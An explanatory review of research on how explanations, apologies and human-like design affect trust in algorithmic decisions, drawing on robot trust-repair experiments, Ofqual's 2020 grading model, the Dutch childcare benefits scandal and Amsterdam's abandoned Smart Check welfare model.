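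The study is small, and the two versions differed in more than the cause they gave. In the error version, the guide said that it had "failed to advise you correctly", which is close to an apology. The choice version had no such admission, so some of the difference may come from the admission rather than the cause. Kox and colleagues mainly measured beliefs, though they also asked how likeable the guide was, which is nearer to a feeling. Students liked the guide less when it had made a choice, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

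It is uncertain how the public classifies the failures of real AI systems. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, sorted people's comments on three kinds of bad answer. People disagreed about both the cause and the seriousness of biased answers. About 12% of responses blamed the system's programming, 9% its training data and 10% the user. About 40% called the error minor and 19% called it major. The experiments on hiring discrimination suggest that bystanders see less prejudice in an algorithm than in a person, so they may be readier than a victim to call its failure a technical one.

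### Robots that apologise and explain

Robotics engineers, who want people to keep working with a robot after it makes a mistake, have studied trust repair more than welfare or credit researchers have. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan. They pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared an attempt at repair with no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

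This average is less favorable to explanation than the one from studies of trust in general, where explainability has a modest but useful link with trust. The difference fits the idea that trust is harder to repair than to build, but the comparison is rough because the two averages come from different tasks and machines.

Repeated failures make trust even harder to repair. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. By the third mistake, none of these responses had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Someone who deals with a welfare office for years may well see that many mistakes.

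Explanations may do more for some beliefs than for others. *Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, summarises an earlier study by the same pair in which explanations did the most for the robot's perceived integrity. That is encouraging because integrity is hard to win back. But Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted in a review that research on robots had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence, the belief that fell further in the experiment by Kox and colleagues.

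Kim's advice to deny a charge of dishonesty does not seem to carry over to robots. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) tried the same design on 82 people playing a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise. Players were most likely to retaliate when the failure looked like one of integrity and the robot denied it. They had presumably seen it break the promise, so this resembles the case in which the accountancy board finds the candidate guilty. Kox and colleagues also mention conflicting results on which failures call for apology and which for denial. The results may conflict because people differ in how much of a mind they think a robot has, a possibility Esterwood and Robert (2023) set out to test in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*. Someone who thinks a robot can't regret anything may find its apology empty.

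One recent study is more favourable to explanation. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire. Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game:

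| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, but only players who knew the reason regained almost all of it. Webb and colleagues suggest that the immediate emotional reaction to a refusal may be separate from the judgement that follows, though this is a guess because the study didn't measure emotion. If they are right, an office that surveys people the day after writing to them could miss a benefit that takes longer to appear.

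There are also reasons to be cautious about the recovery. On a longer questionnaire, trust fell by 5.79 points among players who received the reason and by 6.35 among the others. The researchers stress that only the second fall was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. "I'm busy" is also rude to say to someone fighting a fire, so the comparison may partly measure the effect of rudeness. And the robot had an excellent reason, because it was saving somebody's life, whereas the city has to defend counting the applicant's addresses.

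Webb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bai and Chen on a robot that did not follow its human partner's instructions. Explanations that blamed outside factors repaired trust best, and those that admitted a failure of integrity repaired it least. An office that cares only about its ratings would therefore blame its software supplier, whether or not the supplier was at fault.

Few of these studies measured how people felt. Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*, say that little is known about the emotions people experience when a robot breaks their trust. Two studies did measure discomfort. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, whichever kind of failure the robot had committed. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), compensation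 was the most effective repair, raising trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort.

Compensation changes the person's situation, which words alone don't do. To do the same for the applicant, the office would have to restore her records, call off the investigation and pay her anything it owed. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the tax authority wrongly demanded large sums from thousands of parents, an explanation without repayment would have left them in debt.

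### Wrong ratings that come with an explanation

An office can't apologise for an error that nobody has noticed, and explanations don't always help people notice one. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to judge six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's rating of how well the applicant suited the job. Three ratings were accurate, and three were 40% too low. Half also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as work experience and final school grade, had affected each rating.

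The charts for the wrong ratings were wrong in the same direction. One showed an applicant's final grade counting heavily against him, although his CV showed that the grade was above average. The researchers expected participants who compared the chart with the CV to notice a problem. Instead, participants who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than those who didn't. The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better but had no detectable effect on how much they said they trusted it or how competent they thought it was.

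The explanation changed reliance in a harmful direction without changing reported trust. The experiment measured behaviour and beliefs but not feelings. It also provides little evidence about repair in the strict sense, because the explanations came with the ratings and nobody admitted an error.

The applicants in this study never saw the charts. A real applicant knows her own record and would notice at once that a chart treated her good grade as a bad one. An explanation that reassures a caseworker may therefore alert the applicant to an error, and give her a new reason for distrust if the caseworker has already accepted the explanation.

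### The A-level grades of 2020

In August 2020, an exams regulator had to explain an automated decision to hundreds of thousands of people at once. The British government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, used a statistical model to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the model then calculated what share of a school's students should get each grade, roughly like this:

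P = C + r(q − p)

P is the share of a school's students who would get a particular grade, and C is the share who got it there in the previous three years. The term q is the share predicted for this year's students from their earlier exam results, using national data, and p is the same prediction for the school's previous students. The term r is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results were available.

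Suppose 10% of a school's students used to get the top grade in a subject, and earlier results predict 14% for this year's class and 12% for previous ones. If r is 1, P is 12%, or three students in a class of 25. The student her teachers ranked fourth would normally miss the top grade, however good her work was.

Students received their grades on 13 August. According to Ofqual, 39.1% of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers had proposed. On the same day Ofqual published a 319-page technical report, which set out the formula, the alternatives it had tested and the reasons for its choice. It had only outlined the approach earlier in the summer. In July the House of Commons Education Committee had urged it to publish the model immediately so that others had time to scrutinise it.

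Students protested in London over the following days. Many objected that the model used their school's past results to grade them, which held back strong students at schools with weak records. Critics also objected that it relied more on teachers' grades in small classes, which are more common in private schools. The technical report confirmed the facts behind both objections, so neither was a misunderstanding. In Kox and colleagues' terms, Ofqual was explaining a choice. It had prioritized keeping grades in line with previous years, which disadvantaged some students.

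On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way and agreed to give each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. This ended the dispute over the model's grades but raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. In September Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the Education Committee that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept the original approach.

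Ofqual's reversal is weak evidence that explanation fails, because it came only four days after Ofqual explained its model, and no comparable group of students went without the explanation. Few 18-year-olds can have read 319 pages of statistics that week, and a short letter to each student about her own grade might have worked better or worse. Universities were also filling their places, so students needed higher grades quickly. Scotland had abandoned its own adjusted grades on 11 August after similar protests, which showed students in England that protest could succeed.

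The report may even have helped the protesters by showing critics exactly how the model worked. If so, the explanation helped people challenge a decision, which is what the Court of Justice of the EU wants explanations to do. Students had little left to protest about once they had their teachers' grades, so the end of the protests doesn't show that they trusted Ofqual again.

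## Explanations that raise trust without earning it

Ofqual's explanation failed to win students over, but an explanation can also win trust that the institution hasn't earned. Suppose the welfare office sends the applicant a friendly letter about how carefully it handles every claim. She calms down and stops keeping copies of what she sends in. Three months later the office loses another file. By the measures most experiments use, the letter repaired her trust, but it left her worse off because the office was no more careful than before.

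### Well-placed trust

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Investors who trusted Bernard Madoff lost billions to his fraud, and some parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their children to measles. In *What ought we do?*, a Holberg Prize interview, O'Neill says trustworthiness matters more than trust, which is only the response to it.

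O'Neill therefore sees little practical use in polls about whom people trust. A poll records a general attitude to journalists or doctors, but someone deciding what to do has to judge a particular office and a particular claim. For that she needs evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation that she can assess. Ofqual's technical report contained plenty of evidence that few students could assess, while a friendly letter is easy to read but contains no evidence.

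Experiments that count any rise in trust as a success have the same weakness as the polls. Imagine that half of a country's welfare offices use a sound model and half use a flawed one. The table shows how many residents might trust their local model after receiving different things:

| What residents receive | Trust a sound model | Trust a flawed model | Average trust | Trust or distrust correctly |
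|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reassurance without evidence | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Evidence they can assess | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Only the evidence helped residents tell the two models apart, but a researcher who measured only average trust would conclude that it did nothing and would recommend the reassurance. Honest and dishonest offices are about equally likely to send a reassuring letter, so by Bayes' rule the letter shouldn't change anyone's mind.

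Atf and Lewis take a related distinction from Natasha Dwyer, who studies digital design. *Trust enforcement* means presenting selected facts to make people trust something. *Trust empowerment* means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. Atf and Lewis include both kinds in their definition of trust, so their average correlation doesn't show how much of the trust was well placed.

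Dwyer (2011), in *Traces of Digital Trust*, uses "trust-enablement" to mean helping people come to trust or distrust on their own terms. The idea came from Piotr Cofta's team at British Telecom. On this view, neither result is better in general, since trust can expose people to exploitation and distrust can make them miss opportunities. *Reflections on Measuring the Trust Empowerment Potential of a Digital Environment* concludes that a rise in trust is the wrong test for a system meant to help people decide. A rise in confidence would also be a poor test, because an empty explanation can make people feel surer too.

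Dwyer thinks trust is so personal that nobody else can say whether it is correct, while O'Neill thinks people often get it wrong. Each seems right about part of the decision to trust. If an office loses one file in twenty, a resident who believes it never loses any is mistaken. But whether she should send it her original birth certificate, given that rate, depends on how hard the certificate would be for her to replace, which she knows better than anyone else.

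On either view, an explanation can work properly and still leave someone distrustful. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin advocates models simple enough for people to inspect, but she and her colleagues accept that such models may also produce distrust. Atf and Lewis quote them as saying that these models "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them." So the applicant's anger at finding that her addresses added 0.7 to her score does not mean that the explanation failed.

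*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that people don't need to see inside a model to trust it, and that seeing inside isn't enough. They care about how the model behaves, which they can learn by giving it cases and watching the results. A weak transparent model can deserve less trust than a strong opaque one. The paper recommends evidence about behaviour that different audiences can understand. For a welfare office, this might be the share of people with the applicant's score whom investigators eventually clear. The applicant would learn more about the model's accuracy from that figure than from her table of contributions.

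### Placebo explanations

A *placebo explanation* has the form of a reason but gives no information. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a copier.

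Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a diet app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebo explanations and ten saw real ones. In the placebo version, the app told participants it needed the mother's age, weight and height because its algorithm takes them into account. The real version added that the algorithm uses them to calculate, for example, her minimum calorie intake. The app recommended a salad for lunch, even though participants had been told that the mother disliked salad.

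| Out of ten people | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues only describe these results, because the groups were so small. If only chance were at work, a difference in trust as large as the one between the first two groups would appear less than 1% of the time, and a difference in salads as large as theirs about 9% of the time. So the placebo probably raised trust, but its effect on behaviour is much less certain.

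However, the placebo did include a claim about quality, though no evidence for it. People read that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The "real" explanations described an algorithm that did not exist, because the researchers had simulated the app, but ten out of ten people trusted it.

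Henning and Langenbach found a similar result in a much larger experiment with official letters, where even the empty sentence about "applicable regulations" made decisions seem fairer.

But empty or false explanations don't always raise trust. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from an AI. Some received "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI reached its prediction. Fewer of these people followed the AI, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. One possible reason is that most people have opinions about songs, so an explanation gives them something to disagree with, whereas few have their own view of how many calories their mother needs. The welfare applicant is more like the Eurovision listeners, because she knows why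 she moved house and where her records went.

Explanations can also lower trust for poor reasons. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) describes an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of how accurate it had been when they used it. An office with an accurate model and confusing explanations could lose trust it deserves.

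Eiband and colleagues suggest using placebo explanations as a comparison group in experiments, which the Dutch police studies lacked, and as placeholders until a system has enough information to give a real explanation. A placeholder seems harmless in a diet app, but in a letter about a fraud investigation, someone could mistake it for a real explanation while her time to object runs out.

### Feeling that one understands

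Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people who believe they can get an explanation of an algorithm feel that they understand it better, even if they never read the explanation. The researchers propose that having access makes people feel empowered, and that people mistake this feeling for understanding. People may then rely on the algorithm without good reason. The effect depends on what the explanation is about and on whether people expect it to help them use the algorithm more effectively.

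If this applies to public offices, a link at the bottom of a letter could reassure many people who never click on it. A legal right to an explanation might do the same for people who never use it. But in the study by Dong and colleagues, a right of appeal did not make people noticeably more favorable to the AI, so feeling empowered may not be enough when people would lose their income if refused.

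Controls can similarly mislead people. *The illusion of control* (2018) reports that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, people often blamed themselves, even if the controls worked at random. An appeal form that nobody reads might also keep applicants satisfied for a while, and those whose appeals failed might assume they had filled it in badly.

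People can also be wrong about how well they understand human decisions. Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner argued in 2022 that people feel they understand human decision-makers better than algorithms, although both are largely opaque to them. This is partly because people assume that others decide much as they would, and are less ready to assume this about a machine. If the city replaced its model with an official, the applicant might therefore feel better informed without learning anything about how the official decides. She could at least ask him, though his answer might not be accurate either.

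The same caution applies to the reasons a chatbot gives for its own answers. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that after-the-fact explanations of complex systems, including language models, often don't match what the system computed.

### Warmth, apologies and human-like design

An office can try to change feelings directly by writing more warmly, apologising, or giving its chatbot a name and a face. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested human-like design on 1,256 people, nearly all of them American. Participants asked an AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a picture of a computer or a photo of a person, either a code number or the name "David", and either a machine-like or a friendly style. Cognitive and affective trust did not differ significantly across the eight combinations.

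However, people who perceived the adviser as more human-like trusted it more. Perceived human-likeness correlated with both affective trust (0.59) and cognitive trust (0.39). In the researchers' models, each extra point of perceived human-likeness on a seven-point scale went with 0.40 points more affective trust and 0.22 points more cognitive trust.

These results are compatible, because the design had only a small effect on how human the adviser seemed. The fully human-like version scored 0.57 points higher than the fully machine-like one. If seeming more human really does increase trust, the expected difference between these versions is

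affective trust: 0.57 × 0.40 ≈ 0.23 points

cognitive trust: 0.57 × 0.22 ≈ 0.13 points

The experiment had only about 157 people per version, so it could easily have missed differences of this size. But people may also have described the adviser as more human because they liked its answers, rather than the reverse.

People with more cognitive trust also thought it less risky to follow the adviser's recommendation. People with more affective trust did not, and in one analysis they thought it slightly riskier. Reani and colleagues write in the abstract that both kinds of trust reduced perceived risk, but their detailed results support this only for cognitive trust. They suggest that affective trust may reflect warmth or liking without making people feel safe. If a welfare office gave its chatbot a friendly face, applicants might like the chatbot and still dread the investigation.

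An AI that seems human could still mislead the people most vulnerable to bad advice. Human-likeness was indirectly linked to lower perceived risk through cognitive trust, and this link was stronger among people who said they knew little about finance (−0.093 per point) than among those who said they knew a lot (−0.060). A friendly tone doesn't make an investment safer, and beginners are less able to check the advice.

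It would be absurd to conclude that offices should write coldly. People deserve courtesy whether or not it makes them more trusting. The same measure can be courteous or manipulative, depending on what goes with it:

| Measure | Ordinary courtesy | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Warm wording | Acknowledging that an investigation is stressful, and clearly stating the deadline for objecting | Using the same kind words to draw attention away from the deadline |
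| Apology | Admitting that the office lost a file, and restoring it | Expressing regret to stop a complaint, and leaving the file lost |
| Human-like design | A chatbot that is polite and obviously a chatbot | A name and photo that make people think a caseworker has read their claim |

In the right-hand column, the office gives people a false impression or keeps them from something they would want to know or do. The office would also have reason to worry if people found out why it chose that wording. By contrast, a caseworker who says "I'm sorry, this must be worrying" can happily admit that she wanted to make the applicant feel better.

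In a less clear case, an office might test five polite openings for its letters and keep the one that leads to the fewest complaints. Every opening could be truthful, and no official need intend harm. But if the winning version discourages people with good complaints as much as people with bad ones, the office will correct fewer of its mistakes. To check for this, it could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of the cases that received each version, including cases where nobody complained. A good letter would reduce complaints mainly among people the office had treated correctly.

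### What unfounded distrust costs

*The Elephant in the Room*, a textbook chapter on trust and AI, advises anyone who wants people's trust to "be trustworthy". It adds that getting people to feel more positive about AI is the wrong goal. But being trustworthy isn't always enough, since some parents refused the MMR vaccine even though it deserved their trust. People can be harmed as badly by distrusting a good system as by trusting a poor one.

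Suppose a city lets applicants choose whether officials or a model screens their claims. Officials send 10% of honest applicants to a needless investigation, and the model sends 6%. If 400 honest applicants choose the officials only because they wrongly believe that the model makes more mistakes, about 16 more of them will face a needless investigation than if they had chosen the model. The harm could be greater for a group that officials are prejudiced against, if the model treats that group more fairly. A reassuring letter with no evidence in it might persuade half of the 400 to switch, which would spare about eight people an investigation. One could reasonably ask why the city shouldn't send it.

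One answer is that the letter would work just as well if the error rates were reversed, and eight more people would then face a needless investigation. Applicants can't tell which is the case. The officials may not know either, especially if they chose the model themselves and would be embarrassed to find that it was worse. If the city knows that the model makes fewer mistakes, it can publish both error rates. Applicants could then use the rates to decide whether to switch, and those in a city with a worse model would have good reason not to.

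Some people won't believe the city's figures, however accurate they are. An outside auditor could check the figures, and O'Neill thinks the purpose of audits is to give people who can't inspect an institution themselves an indirect way to judge it. But she also points out that public trust fell during the decades when institutions became more accountable. She blames this partly on real misconduct and partly on systems that produce information ordinary people can't use. So an audit of a welfare model would have to report something as plain as "6 in 100 honest applicants were investigated".

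Some applicants may accept the figures and still choose an official, because they would rather explain themselves to a person. Their choice may be reasonable if they think a hearing is worth a higher risk of investigation. The welfare applicant doesn't have this choice, because her city uses the model for everyone. She could lose the benefit if her distrust leads her to abandon her claim to avoid dealing with the office again. A caseworker could prevent that by calling her and helping her replace the missing records, even if she still distrusted the model.

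## Amsterdam's explainable welfare model

From 2019 to 2023 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a real welfare model much like the one in the applicant's invented case. Officials explained it in detail to a council that represented benefit recipients, but the council distrusted the model both before and after the explanation. The city eventually dropped Smart Check because it might discriminate.

### The childcare benefits scandal

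Dutch people already had good reason to distrust such models. The national tax authority had used an algorithm to flag suspicious childcare benefit claims, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* reports that nationality was one of the risk factors it used. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, most of them on low incomes and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities. For years it did not answer parents who asked what they had done wrong. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

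Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises newspaper reporting that the finance ministry mistakenly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which makes any count uncertain.

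In the autumn of 2021, *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag* (Van der Grient and Kay, 2021) surveyed 1,085 parents who had reported that they might be victims. Of these, 64% had little or no trust in the government. Asked about their recent feelings, 59% said they often or always felt powerless, 50% angry and 36% afraid. Some no longer dared to claim benefits. The true figures may be worse, because the compensation agency's staff did the telephone interviews, and the most distrustful parents may not have wanted to talk to them.

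The scandal also affected people it had not harmed. For *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties*, Kanne and Driessen (2021) polled 1,448 adults, and 71% said the scandal had damaged their trust in the government. Only 54% said they knew in any detail what it was about, so at least 17% had lost trust without knowing the details. Many respondents wrote that they were angry because the government systematically distrusts and discriminates against its citizens.

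Compensation has been slow. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation was handling about 300 compensation cases a month but needed to handle 675 to meet the end-of-2027 target. A court in The Hague has also held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling in parliament in December (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

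The tax authority's model was opaque, so it made sense for Amsterdam to build one that people could inspect. But the people in the poll were mainly angry about a government that treats its citizens as suspects, and Smart Check was still a tool for deciding whom to suspect.

### A model built to be open

Amsterdam's caseworkers were already sending suspicious applications to investigators, who can ask for bank records and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), it aimed to keep people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year from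 facing debt collection and save €2.4 million.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so staff could see how much each factor added to a score. It used 15 factors, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

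The city also described the model in the public Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the kinds of data used and explains that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision. It also says the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now marks the model as out of use, but it still listed these advantages after an edit in September 2025.

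Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved the project. The Participation Council did not.

### The Participation Council's objections

The council advised the city on welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City employees first presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021. They explained the model's purpose, its data and factors, the bias analysis and the effect on staff's work, then took questions. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalls wanting to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

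In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. Only around 3% of benefit applications were fraudulent, it argued, so using the algorithm was disproportionate. Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, an account on the platform Openresearch.amsterdam, gives three concerns behind this advice:

- Treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory.
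- The city would process too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The first concern suggests that the explanation at least informed the council. The council learned which factors the model used and objected to one of them, and the city then removed it, along with others that might discriminate.

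The second is about whether the benefits justify the intrusion, and explaining the score doesn't settle that. At a rate of 3%, about 48 of every 1,600 applications would be fraudulent, and the city would also run the other 1,552 applicants' data through the model. The council's figure understates how many cases the city was looking for, because the city also used the model to look for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt.

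The third concern came just after the city had explained the model to the council at length, but being told about a project does not give people a say in it. Amsterdam's elected city councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, felt that officials were informing the councillors rather than asking them to vote.

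### "Too much emotion"

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He told the reporters that there was "too much emotion in that group" about the whole benefits process. "They were very scared there was going to be another scandal," he added.

Some evidence supports his view. Van der Vliet herself says "we distrusted it from the start", so the distrust came before the explanation. The members also had years of experience with the welfare office, and the national scandal was recent, so they probably had some feelings about the system.

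But de Koning joined the team after the council had withdrawn, so his impression of its members may be second-hand. Fear of another scandal also includes a prediction that the model would harm innocent people, which the city could test. The letter gave reasons, and people without the same history came to similar conclusions. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, recommended stopping in November 2023. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. A benefit recipient's fear doesn't make the same argument less reasonable.

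It's harder to say whether the council's distrust would have responded to reasons. By Goelzer's account, the city removed year of birth after receiving the council's advice, so the letter doesn't show that members ignored this change. The city never met their other two objections, so we can't tell whether doing so would have eased their distrust.

### The first model and the repair

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

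Whether this counts as bias depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first two measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, but on the third it was harder on Dutch ones, because a flag against a Dutch person was more often wrong. The measures are linked:

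wrongly flagged in the group = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

This is 34.6% × 39.6% ≈ 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 53.0% × 33.3% ≈ 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants. If the true rate of problems differs between two groups, making one of these measures equal will generally make another less equal. The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a political choice, which the score's list of contributions would not show.

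To reduce the bias, the data scientists reweighted the training data. In past cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite in cases that had not warranted investigation. The difference in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared, although the gap between parents and other people widened. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, and the city went ahead with it.

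### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time investigations had consequences for the applicants, and the bias went the other way. The table shows whom each process was more likely to flag wrongly:

| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Roughly equal | Men |
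| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The comparison with caseworkers is imperfect because the model had replaced their screening during the pilot.

Openresearch.amsterdam describes the results more favourably, saying that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the city's own data doesn't support this. The platform also calls the bias test inconclusive, which is more plausible. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but a model that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The real evidence would be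 stronger if it included more wrong flags. A flag was also counted as wrong merely because staff later saw no need to investigate, and the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective.

The reason for the extra investigations is clearer. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose those shares were exactly 50% in training and 7% among real applicants, and that the model was otherwise accurate. Someone with a score of 0.56 would then have these odds of warranting investigation:

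(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

This is a probability of about 9% rather than 56%. In an additive model, the whole correction falls on the starting value, which should have been about 2.6 lower in log-odds, and every factor's contribution stays the same. An applicant could therefore check each contribution and find nothing wrong, even though her score was far too high. The city could have fixed much of this by raising the threshold, but it would have needed to look at results for many people to discover the problem.

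In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council was right that the model might discriminate and that its benefits were doubtful. The bias in the pilot was not against migrants, though the childcare scandal might have led people to expect that. Being right doesn't prove that the council's judgement was good, since a group that opposed every algorithm would have been right about this one too. But the experts who approved the project did worse. On 12 December 2023 the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the elected councillors agreed (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). There is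 no evidence that this was related to Smart Check.

### Back to the caseworkers

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, found the decision to stop hard to accept. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Many of de Zwart's objections to the model also apply to caseworkers, and the city can't reduce their bias by reweighting, as it can with a model. Berkers has a good point, because if the model and the caseworkers are about equally biased, stopping the model doesn't protect applicants from bias and removes a system whose calculations outsiders could inspect.

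This would not have surprised Van der Vliet, who says her group had always called the existing process discriminatory. She distrusted the welfare office as well as the model, so evidence that the model was no worse than the office would hardly have reassured her. A model clearly fairer than the caseworkers might have reassured her, but the city never had one.

Groot Wassink accepted in a draft letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*) that the city can't prevent bias because every human being has some. He planned to add random checks to the ones staff start when something looks suspicious. Random checks show how common problems are in each group. If they found problems equally often among men and women while staff kept picking out women, the city would have evidence of bias. By mid-2025, a promised report on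 human bias in the welfare process had been postponed several times.

### Trust that nobody measured

The explanation failed to win the council's support, but we don't know how it affected the members' trust. Nobody asked them how much they trusted the city, or how angry or afraid they were, before the first presentation and after the last. The meetings might have made them trust the officials a little more and the model less. The details might also have deepened a mild suspicion by giving members more grounds for it. An advisory council can reject a proposal even if its members trust the people behind it.

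Ordinary applicants may have cared much less about the model than the council's members, who were campaigners and representatives. The register entry doesn't mention sending applicants their own scores or what contributed to them, and few applicants probably looked the model up. The case therefore tests explaining a system to representatives rather than explaining a decision to the person it affects.

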